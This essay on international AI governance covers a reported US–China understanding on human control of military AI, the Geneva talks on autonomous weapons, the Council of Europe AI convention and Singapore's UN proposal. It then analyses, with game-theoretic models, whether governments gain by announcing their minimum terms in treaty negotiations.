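The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. He put it in three ways, all of which appear in Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report:

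- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Under the first version, a person would have to take part whenever a drone chose a target. The effect of the second would depend on what counts as a major action. Under the third, an officer could order an attack and leave every later choice to the drones.

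No written statement released after the talks contains the AI understanding, according to a later report by VOA. The understanding is known mainly from Bessent's interview, with some support from Trump, who spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference the same day. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration that week, reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

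The new understanding, reached in Shenzhen, applies to military action generally, while the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new understanding binds the two governments less, because it has no agreed wording against which to judge a breach, whereas in 2024 each side included the point in its own published account of the meeting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the principle but wanted clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

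The narrower readings fit better with other US actions. In September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability in the armed forces have not passed. If both governments already intended to keep a person somewhere in the chain of command, neither gave anything up in Shenzhen, and outsiders can learn little from the understanding about the minimum terms either would accept.

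Trump gave a slightly better idea of American limits in other comments on the trip. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation was "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation", according to VOA. These statements leave room for a bilateral deal with low economic costs, but much less for an international regulator. In them, Trump didn't say how much cost would be too much. The two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

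### Autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree whether to negotiate a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. These talks are the clearest example of states bargaining over AI in public, because for more than a decade governments and campaigners have published proposals, counted supporters and named opponents. The talks concern military uses rather than frontier AI itself, but they involve several of the same governments.

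The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. The CCW is a framework convention, which means it leaves specific duties to later protocols. It has five so far, including one on blinding lasers. In an interview on the podcast Global Dispatches, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the subject to a 2013 report by a UN human rights expert. CCW states began discussing the subject in 2014.

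#### Two tiers

Many of these states came to favour a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibited weapons are usually those that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war, for instance because their users can't predict or control what they will hit. For the rest, the treaty would limit the types of target and where and for how long a weapon may operate, and would require human supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a version in 2021 that would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

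A state's agreement to two tiers doesn't tell us much about what it would give up, because that depends on which weapons are banned. China suggested in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition listed five characteristics, including that humans have no way to stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to exceed their expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a state could sign a ban on it while giving up almost nothing. Signing the ICRC's version might require a state to abandon weapons it was already building.

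In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty based on the two-tier approach by 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later public appeal, asked governments to agree on limits for AI in general by the same year. In November 2026, however, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations rather than concluding a treaty, though it also mentioned his hope for a binding deal that year.

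The United States has preferred national policy and voluntary commitments. A January 2023 Defense Department directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The following month the US government launched a political declaration on military AI, which other states could endorse without taking on legal duties. In March 2023 it joined the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles that applied existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons and included some prohibitions. These texts date from the Biden administration, so they don't establish what the Trump administration would accept, but they show that American reluctance to accept new binding law predates the current government.

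#### The proposal and the result

In 2023, CCW states asked a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. Postponing that main question let them work together for a while, because states that wanted a treaty and states that didn't could both support the request.

The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, American and Russian representatives first deleted or weakened several widely supported provisions. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account of who was to blame is not neutral. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still described the report at a forum in New York as "Not the ceiling, it is the floor", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government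 leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). It was a floor only in the sense that supporters hoped to build on it, since nobody had promised to refuse weaker terms.

Support for a treaty shrank as the commitment became more specific. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for one. A little over 70 states signed statements in September saying they were ready to start negotiating in November, according to the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty. Only seven put forward a formal proposal: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Some of the 130 must be outside the CCW, which has 128 parties, including the treaty's opponents. Even so, the drop from 130 to just over 70 suggests that many governments support a treaty in principle but are less willing to press for one at a particular meeting.

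The seven states asked for an expert group to negotiate a sixth CCW protocol in three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027, and to deliver a draft by the end of that year. Their proposal named no prohibitions or restrictions, and referred instead to the elements that the experts had agreed in September. This made it easier to support, because a state could vote to negotiate without knowing what it would have to give up. But it also gave opponents less reason to think that the eventual rules would be tolerable.

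Løvold expected the United States and Russia to seek a weaker mandate, with voluntary measures instead of law, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and more time without a firm deadline. On 21 November, a day after the conference was scheduled to end, states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, and the CCW still decides by consensus. The mandate has an end date, which is more than Løvold predicted, but the date is for further work on a possible agreement, not for a treaty.

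Activists blamed the United States and Russia for the result. The Associated Press reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia most for obstruction during the final week. It added that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons, wants fewer restrictions. This matches Løvold's forecast and earlier American policy, so the general direction of the US position is fairly clear, but its exact terms are harder to establish without the government's own statement to the conference.

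#### What the states' choices reveal

Under the consensus rule, any one of the seven could have blocked the decision. None did, even though Austria's foreign minister had said in September that "the time for discussions" was over. They seem to have preferred two more years of talks to the collapse of the process, so a mandate to negotiate was apparently their target, not their minimum. On the other side, the United States and Russia could also have blocked the decision but chose to keep talking about a possible accord.

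The opponents may have made this choice because they preferred to negotiate in a forum where they have a veto. If the CCW talks had failed, supporters could have gone to the UN General Assembly or written their own treaty, as other coalitions did for landmines and cluster munitions, and the opponents would have had no veto. The seven did not find that alternative attractive enough to walk out. It would probably produce stronger rules, but the states building the most advanced autonomous weapons could stay outside them.

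Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, set the only explicit minimum before the conference. She said that "nothing less than a time-bound negotiation mandate" on a binding treaty would suffice. The conference produced less, and her organisation complained of a "watered-down mandate". The coalition has no vote, so it could press governments but couldn't stop them from agreeing to less. If one of the seven states had set the same minimum, it would have had to choose between blocking the deal and backing down in public.

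### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced a binding treaty on AI, while the Geneva talks deadlocked over whether to have binding law at all. The Council's members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council adopted it in May 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

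The hardest issue for the negotiators was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission, which had been working on the EU's own AI Act, wanted it to, but the United States, with some support, wanted it to bind only public bodies. The United States also asked to exclude civil society groups from the drafting sessions, reportedly because it didn't want anyone outside the delegations to see its negotiating positions.

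Article 3 contains the compromise. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it joins and can change it later.

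If the United States would have refused any treaty that imposed duties directly on its companies, and the EU would have refused one that ignored companies, then a single rule for everybody would have left no bargaining range, and letting each party choose how to deal with companies created one. The EU could have a treaty that dealt with companies, and the United States could decide for itself what that meant.

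In return, the EU accepted uncertainty about what other parties would do, since "appropriate measures" could range from strict legislation to very little. The treaty also excludes national defence, and doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those exclusions cover many of the subjects on which a frontier AI agreement would be hardest to reach. A state that signs the treaty takes on its duties only when it ratifies.

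The convention is one of the few binding AI texts that show what the United Kingdom would sign. Britain's other AI commitments are mostly political. At Bletchley Park in 2023, it persuaded 27 other countries and the EU to endorse a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The two governments refused for different reasons, so Britain's refusal alone doesn't show that it wanted less international governance.

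### Singapore and the case for ambiguity

On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

Balakrishnan worried about losing control of autonomous systems, people misusing AI to build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and severe political and economic disruption. He called for rigorous tests before developers deploy a system, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also thought the world might need an institution to set common technical standards, and mentioned the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy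 Agency as examples. Both are large UN-linked bodies, but the Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear sites, so it matters considerably which one a new AI institution would resemble.

He asked that all states have a meaningful stake in the arrangements, including those without advanced models or much money. This addresses a concern that Dwan described from her work on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them access to AI, much as they felt nuclear non-proliferation had restricted their access to nuclear technology. China's partnerships with 28 countries appeal to the same concern. Poorer states would be reluctant to sign a convention that offered them only restrictions.

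Singapore dropped its demand for a halt to frontier development. Balakrishnan said it was "too late" for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Singapore got nothing in return, but it lost little, because it couldn't have imposed a halt on American or Chinese developers. Dropping the demand might make Washington and Beijing more willing to consider the rest of the proposal. It might equally weaken any other government that still wanted a halt, since opponents can now quote a supporter of international rules who thinks it unrealistic.

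The word "explore" commits Singapore to very little. Balakrishnan did not say which duties a convention should contain, whether it would be worth having without the United States or China, or what Singapore would refuse to sign. In the same week, however, his government backed a firmer goal than the one in the speech. It joined the EU and more than 20 countries in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation.

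This openness looks like bad strategy on one view of middle powers, the states that have some influence in AI but don't lead it. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some of them can gain influence from ambiguity. These "technological swing states", as she calls them, have important technology and enough independence from Washington and Beijing that neither can take their support for granted. Her case studies are South Korea, Singapore and India.

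She argues that modern AI models are too complex for anybody to explain fully how they reach their outputs, and that companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep them secret. Regulators therefore can't rely on seeing inside a model and depend instead on outside procedures such as audits, certification and disclosure rules. Drug regulators similarly approved some medicines based on trials before anybody fully understood how the medicines worked. In her view, a swing state can offer to design procedures that could be acceptable under both superpowers' systems.

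Tran identifies three ways for such states to use this position. They can delay and hedge until the technology and politics are clearer. They can align selectively, working with one superpower on some issues and with the other on different ones. They can also act as intermediaries who translate between competing sets of rules. All three are easier for a government that hasn't announced a fixed position, because both superpowers still have a reason to court it. Hiding the minimum it would accept might bring such a government better offers from both.

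Tran doesn't assume that a swing state's position automatically gives it leverage, or that what looks like strategy was always deliberate. Small states may also stay vague because their ministries disagree or haven't decided what they want.

Singapore's conduct fits only part of the argument. It gave up some of its freedom to hedge by joining the call for binding oversight, and it publicly favoured a global approach that Trump had rejected. But it stayed vague about the least it would accept and about how strong the new institutions should be, and it took neither superpower's side. Its suggestion of shared standards and testing is close to the intermediary role that Tran describes. A state can apparently be open about its target and still keep most of the benefits of ambiguity, because rivals and partners most want to know how little it would accept.

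It is too early to say whether this has earned Singapore any influence. A fair test would compare Singapore with similar states that kept quiet, and look at outcomes such as whether each state helped design the institutions or got a clause it wanted. The autonomous weapons talks offer a rough comparison, but only on openness. Brazil, Mexico and the other five states were also open about their target, and got much less than they asked for. But ambiguity probably would not have helped them, because the states they had to persuade objected to binding rules and each had a veto.

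## In theory, does announcing a minimum help or hurt a negotiator?

Announcing a minimum can help or hurt a negotiator, because the phrase may mean several things. A government can truthfully disclose the least it would accept. It can publicly bind itself to refuse anything below some high figure. Or it can announce both its target and its fallback terms, so that everyone knows which weaker package it would sign.

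Take states A and B again, with a gain of 100 to divide and minimums of 30 and 20, so that A's share can lie anywhere from 30 to 80. Suppose B learns A's minimum but A doesn't learn B's. B can offer 31 and claim that it can't offer more. A has no way to check this, and 31 is better than no deal, so A will probably end up with little more than 30. A is at a disadvantage because only its minimum has been disclosed. If each knew the other's minimum, A could hold out for more, and evenly dividing the 50 left after both minimums are met would give A 55 and B 45.

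Now suppose A makes itself unable to accept less than 60. B can have either 40 or no deal, which is worth 20 to B, so it gains by accepting 40. But B can use the same tactic. If both bind themselves to 60, their demands add up to 120, and either one of them backs down or the talks fail.

A tiered announcement is harder to judge. If A says it wants 70 but would settle for 45, B may well see no reason to offer more than 45. Whether B has a reason depends on what it has to do, or give up, to get the fallback.

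### Why tied hands can be a strength

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for binding oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the problem that logic alone can't determine which deal the two sides will reach. Both sides are better off with any deal inside the bargaining range than with no deal, so whatever the proposed split, at least one side would have accepted less, and the other side knows it.

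Thomas Schelling argues that a negotiator can win by giving up the freedom to retreat. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he isn't bluffing when he refuses to go higher. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

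Governments have rough equivalents. A president negotiating under a law that Congress can't change in time has a firmer position than one free to make the best deal available. Leaders can also stir up public opinion until any concession looks like appeasement. The Schelling conjecture rests on constraints like these.

Schelling set many conditions for a commitment to work. The other side must see and understand it, or the negotiator has given up flexibility for nothing. It must also arrive before the other side makes its own commitment. If A and B bargain by letter and each signs a final demand before the other's arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions. And the demand must leave the other side better off than no deal. A can't get 85 by binding itself to 85, because B would refuse the remaining 15. So A needs a fair idea of B's minimum before committing.

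The commitment must also be hard to undo. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and offer a small payment to cancel the bet. Similarly, B could lobby the legislators who restricted A, or offer something to an industry that had demanded the restriction.

An announced minimum also works better if people can tell whether the negotiator got what was promised. Schelling thought that round numbers and principles made better commitments than arbitrary figures. He also thought that adding new subjects to the talks gave a committed party a way out, because nobody could then compare the result with the original demand. An AI agreement would combine compute thresholds, inspections, chip controls and other measures. A leader who had promised "real inspections" could probably describe several different treaties as a success, which makes the promise easier to keep but less useful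 as leverage.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's work on bargaining reflects the assumptions of microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War, which led him to misrepresent the crises in Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples. This is a serious objection to his history but a weaker one to his argument, which needs only some negotiators to be able to bind themselves. Schelling didn't think all of them could, and noted that nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or unreliable.

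A contest of commitments does not have to end badly, either. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models negotiators whose demands determine how much they lose by conceding. In the model, negotiators who know each other well agree immediately. As the losses from conceding become very large, the predicted division is the Kalai solution, which in its simplest form gives both sides equal gains over no deal, or the 55–45 split in the running example.

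### When both sides make public demands

*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar 2005) turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. Before the talks, each negotiator can publicly commit to obtaining a certain share. They then trade offers and counteroffers until they agree. A negotiator who accepts less than the public demand incurs an *audience cost*, the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down from a public statement.

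A simplified version shows where the leverage comes from. Let $d$ be A's public demand, $m$ its original minimum and $k$ the cost of each point by which the deal falls short of the demand. A will accept a share $x$ below its demand only if

$$x-k(d-x)\ge m$$

which means that

$$x\ge\frac{m+kd}{1+k}$$

Suppose A demands 60 and loses half a point for each point the treaty falls short. Its minimum then rises from 30 to 40. A still values a treaty worth 35 more than no treaty, but its leader would now do worse by signing one than by refusing. B therefore has to offer more than it otherwise would.

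Now suppose B can do this too, by demanding 50, and faces the same cost for backing down. Assume they settle on the split that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction for patient negotiators who trade offers. The table shows what each side keeps after paying any audience cost.

| Public demands | A keeps | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
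| Neither makes one | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Only A, for 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Only B, for 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 52.5 | 42.5 | 95 |

Whatever B does, A is better off making its demand. It gets 60 instead of 55 if B stays quiet, and 52.5 instead of 50 if B makes a demand too. The same is true for B. So both make demands, settle on the 55–45 split they would have reached anyway, and each lose 2.5 points at home for breaking a promise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Leventoğlu and Tarar find that it arises when the two negotiators face fairly similar penalties for backing down. If only one of them has an audience that would punish a retreat, that negotiator gains leverage.

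Secret talks can avoid this problem, because voters can't punish a government for dropping a demand they never heard about. Both sides then keep the full 100 points. This works only if both stay silent, and each can still gain 5 points by being the only one to speak in public, so a government that expects a leak may want to leak first.

### Talks that can end in war

In the 2005 model, rival commitments reduce what the two sides gain from a deal. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, show that they can also prevent a deal. In their model, two countries dispute something divisible, such as territory, and either can go to war instead of accepting an offer. War harms both, so some peaceful division is better for both. The running example fits this model if each side has an even chance of winning all 100 points and war does 20 points of damage to A and 30 to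 B. A then expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, and B expects 50 − 30 = 20.

Suppose both leaders publicly demand 60, and that going to war brings no audience cost because a leader who fights hasn't backed down. If a leader loses one point for each point of shortfall, the formula puts A's new minimum at 45 and B's at 40. These add up to 85, so peace is still possible. If a leader loses four points for each point of shortfall, the minimums rise to 54 and 52, which add up to 106, so no deal is possible. In this example, the bargaining range disappears once the loss per point of shortfall exceeds 2.5 points. Even though both sides know everything about each other, they can still end up at war because each used a public demand to pressure the other.

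Tarar and Leventoğlu also conclude that leaders may claim an issue can't be divided or compromised on simply to extract bigger concessions, so a compromise may still be possible. Donald Trump's opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI might be a true limit on what the United States would sign, or it might be an attempt to get better terms.

Another common defense of public commitments is that backing down hurts a leader, so a leader who makes a public threat must mean it, and the other side learns something that helps avoid a war. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) tests this argument with a model in which one side doesn't know the other's resolve. Suppose B knows that A's minimum is either 30 or 50, but not which, and makes a single offer. If A could get an offer of 50 by binding itself to 50, it would do so even if its minimum were 30.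 To prove that its minimum is 50, A would have to make a demand that it wouldn't make if its minimum were 30. That demand would have to be above 80, which is more than B will ever give, so B would learn A's minimum but the talks would fail.

Even so, a moderate commitment can make agreement more likely. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's minimum is 50. B can offer 50, which A will certainly accept, and keep 50. Or it can offer 30, and keep 70 if A accepts and 20 if it doesn't. That gamble is worth

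$$0.7\times70+0.3\times20=55$$

so B takes it, and the talks fail 30% of the time. Now let A bind itself to 40 whatever its true minimum is. The lowest offer with any chance of success is now 40, and the gamble is worth

$$0.7\times60+0.3\times20=48$$

B would rather offer 50 and be sure of a deal. B learns nothing about A from the commitment, since A makes it in either case. The commitment works by making a low offer less tempting, but only for a fairly narrow set of numbers, which a real government would have to guess.

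### What hidden minimums cost

The arguments so far favour saying little about one's true minimum and perhaps exaggerating it. But if everybody exaggerates, some deals that would benefit both sides will fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even skilful bargaining can't always prevent these failures.

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. Ideally the two would trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Their paper shows that if the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee this, provided that either side may refuse to take part and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, any procedure that always produced the worthwhile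 trades would give the buyer or the seller a reason to lie about what the object is worth to them.

In their main example, each side's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 (rescaled here from 0 to 1). The best possible procedure completes a trade only if the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. One such procedure has both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer with a value of 60 does best to offer about 48, so they miss a trade worth 20. Overall, about 44% of the worthwhile trades never happen, but these are the ones with the least to gain and account for only about 16% of the possible value.

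The result also applies to A and B. A is like a seller who values the item at 30, and B is like a buyer who could pay up to 80. With 50 points to gain, they would probably reach a deal. If the bargaining range were only 10 points wide, as it might be between rivals who distrust each other's inspectors, they could easily fail to reach one.

Announcing minimums would save the lost deals only if each government could believe the other's announcement, because the theorem covers every procedure in which the parties can lie, including one that begins with announcements. An outsider could also save these deals by paying the parties to take part. In the 0-to-100 example, the payment would have to be at least 16.7 points, which is as much as the two parties together would gain on average from making every deal that benefits both.

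The theorem applies only when the parties aren't sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If everybody knew that both A and B had minimums below 50, they could agree in advance to split the 100 equally, and neither would have any reason to lie. The theorem also doesn't apply when minimums can take only a few values. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2, with no trade unless both agree, leads to a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Some AI negotiations may resemble this example, if the main uncertainty is whether a government would allow foreign inspectors at all.

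Later work has relaxed other assumptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and find that fully efficient trade is possible when preferences don't respond too strongly to private information. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study bargaining over two assets rather than one. This setting is closer to a treaty negotiation, in which a government can conceal how much it cares about each provision as well as its overall minimum.

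### Which statements deserve belief

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes two extremes. If the speaker and the listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If their interests are exactly opposed, the listener does just as well by ignoring the speaker.

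*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can be believed, but only about broad ranges. Suppose A knows how many inspections a year are needed to catch cheating, and B thinks any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. B wants to allow exactly the right number, while A would like 10 more than necessary. B can't trust an exact figure, because A would always add 10. The most that A can credibly say is "fewer than 30" or "more than 30". B then allows 15 or 65, the middle of each range. The cutoff is 30 because, if that were exactly the right number, A would like 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so A would gain nothing by choosing the wrong range. If A wanted at least 25 inspections more than necessary, B couldn't believe anything it said about the number.

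Crawford and Sobel also find that communication can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that these coarse messages can form a stable pattern of behaviour, and confirms that the result is right.

When A says "we can't accept less than 50", its interests are almost directly opposed to B's, because A would like B to believe this whether or not it is true. B should therefore give the statement little weight unless A offers some evidence. But B might reasonably believe A's statement that it would consider a treaty with inspections, since A would gain little by spending months negotiating a treaty it would never sign.

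*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If governments could prove their minimums, say by showing that their parliaments had rejected weaker terms, those with high minimums would do so. B would soon take A's silence as a sign that A's minimum was low. Most diplomacy falls between these extremes, because governments can lie but sometimes suffer consequences for it.

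Schelling describes a situation in which a truthful, modest opening is the better choice. A negotiator may have a minimum that is much better than no deal, for example because a legislature won't approve anything weaker. The main danger is that the other side will commit itself to terms the negotiator can't accept. Suppose A needs at least 30, but B thinks A would take 20 and is about to commit publicly to getting 80. The negotiation would then probably fail. A should try to prove its minimum before B makes that commitment, especially if the truth is easier to prove than an exaggeration.

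Disclosure can also bring in allies. A third state may be reluctant to back A's proposal without knowing whether A would abandon it for something much weaker, or insist on terms the third state could never accept. An announcement can also give negotiators a point to settle on. A could end up with any share from 30 to 80, but a public proposal for "equal limits on both sides" may lead each to expect the other to settle there, even if the proposal doesn't reveal anyone's minimum.

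### Negotiators with an audience

Delegates bargain for governments and governments bargain for voters, who can't easily tell how well someone is representing them.

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, models a negotiation in which the public is unsure whether its representative shares its aims, and the representative may know things about the negotiation that the public doesn't. If the public can watch, the representative has reason to take an uncompromising position to look loyal, even when a softer one would get a better result. Behind closed doors the representative gains less from posturing, so the talks are less likely to break down. But it is also harder for the public to discover that its representative has given away something it cared about. Open talks make more sense when the public has good reason to doubt its representative's loyalty.

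Fingleton and Raith (2005) find similar behaviour with a different motive. Their agents want to look skilled at discovering the other side's minimum. Suppose B's minimum is either 20 or 45. A skilled delegate for A finds out which it is, then demands 75 if it is 20 and 50 if it is 45. An unskilled delegate doesn't know but sometimes demands 75 anyway, because a skilled delegate might do so. If B's minimum is 45, that demand leaves B with only 25 and the talks may fail. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, an earlier version of the paper, they conclude that unskilled agents bargain more aggressively when their employers see the whole negotiation than when they see only the result.

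Taking a tough position in front of an audience can help a negotiator. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who are watching can end the talks after the other side rejects their agent's offer. That risk makes the other side less willing to refuse, so the agent can ask for more. A legislature that can stop the talks at any moment gives its negotiator more leverage than voters who can only complain after the treaty is signed.

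A delegate may therefore announce a minimum to look tough, which gives the other side a reason to discount it. A government may also announce one because its ministers benefit from doing so, even when it makes the treaty worse for the country.

### Announcing a target and a fallback together

Suppose A announces both of its draft treaties, first the one worth 70 to it and then the weaker one worth 45. The stronger treaty would leave B with 30 and the weaker one with 55. If B can get the weaker treaty just by refusing the stronger one, it will refuse, and A's fallback will in effect become its opening offer.

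A may even end up with less than 45. B now knows that A will take 45 and may suspect that A would take less, since governments rarely open with their true minimum. If B pushes for the midpoint between 45 and A's real minimum of 30, A will end up with 37.5. If A had announced only the 70 treaty, B would at least have had to find out for itself that A would accept less.

Schelling gives two reasons to expect this problem. First, loopholes weaken a threat when the other side can see them, and a published fallback is a very visible loophole in the demand for the target. Second, someone who could be pressured into choosing a second-best option may do well to eliminate it early. For example, a legislator who votes down a compromise amendment leaves a choice between the full bill and nothing, and no longer has to resist demands to accept the compromise.

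But B doesn't always prefer the fallback, or have the power to choose it.

**The fallback may depend on what others do.** Suppose A offers strict limits on its own AI developers if B matches them, and looser limits if B doesn't. B values A's extra restraint at 20 and loses 12 by matching it. B therefore gains 8 by choosing the stricter tier, so announcing both tiers helps A. If B lost 25 by matching, it would choose the looser tier. B must also believe that A will adopt strict limits if B does, and that A won't if B doesn't. If B expects A to adopt strict limits anyway, for its own safety, B has no reason to match them.

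The condition needs to be something both sides can observe. They could argue about what counts as comparable in "if B adopts comparable safeguards", so a condition such as "if B admits inspectors to its five largest data centres by June" is better because it leaves little room for dispute.

**The fallback may be worse for the other side than the target.** A might say that it will sign a smaller treaty with its allies if B refuses a joint one. The smaller treaty is then A's no-agreement alternative to a deal with B. Its effect on the talks depends on how it would affect B, as the table shows. Each row assumes that A and B would split their gain over no deal equally.

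| What happens if B refuses | Value to A | Value to B | A's share of a joint deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty at all | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Allies' treaty that leaves B unaffected | 45 | 20 | 62.5 |
| Allies' treaty that restricts B's access to chips | 45 | 10 | 67.5 |
| Allies' treaty that makes B safer without binding it | 45 | 40 | 52.5 |

A treaty between A and its allies strengthens A's bargaining position if it hurts outsiders. If the treaty makes everybody safer, B benefits without joining, and A would do slightly worse than if it had no such treaty to offer. The announcement is believable if A prefers the smaller treaty to nothing, because A then needs no special commitment to follow through.

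**The fallback may expire.** A can offer the 45 treaty until the end of the year and nothing weaker than the 70 treaty afterwards. This discourages B from accepting 45 in principle and then spending another year bargaining it down. It doesn't help A get the 70 treaty, because B will take the weaker one in December. The deadline also isn't convincing if A can easily extend it. In January, A would still value the weaker treaty at 45 and no deal at 30, so B may expect an extension. A deadline is more credible if the negotiators' legal authority runs out, or if a growing stock of AI chips will make the old terms useless.

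### More parties and a shared danger

Most of these models have two parties dividing a fixed amount. With more parties, commitments are more likely to clash. If ten states each commit to accepting no less than 12 out of 100, their demands add up to 120. No single demand looks unreasonable, and it isn't obvious who should back down. The others may also be able to reach a deal without a committed state, which is impossible when there are only two parties.

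Hidden information can do less damage in an ordinary market when there are more parties. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of work showing that trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each then has less influence on the price. A treaty against a common danger differs from that market because every state benefits from the others' restraint, whether or not it restrains itself, so each has a reason to understate how much the treaty is worth to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Laffont and Maskin had found a similar conflict between efficiency and voluntary participation for public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them.

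Tiered offers also work differently when many states are negotiating. If A promises stricter limits once "enough" other states adopt them, each state may hope that the others will meet the condition without it. A can avoid this by naming the states that must take part, but then any one of them can block the higher tier and demand something in return for joining.

A shared danger changes how much two states gain from a deal, as well as how they divide that gain. Suppose A publishes convincing evidence that an unrestricted AI race is more dangerous than either state had thought, so that failing to reach a deal is worth 15 points less to each. Their minimums fall to 15 and 5, and the bargaining range widens from 50 points to 80. An even split of the gain still gives A 55 points. A has revealed a lower minimum but lost nothing, because B's minimum has fallen by the same amount.

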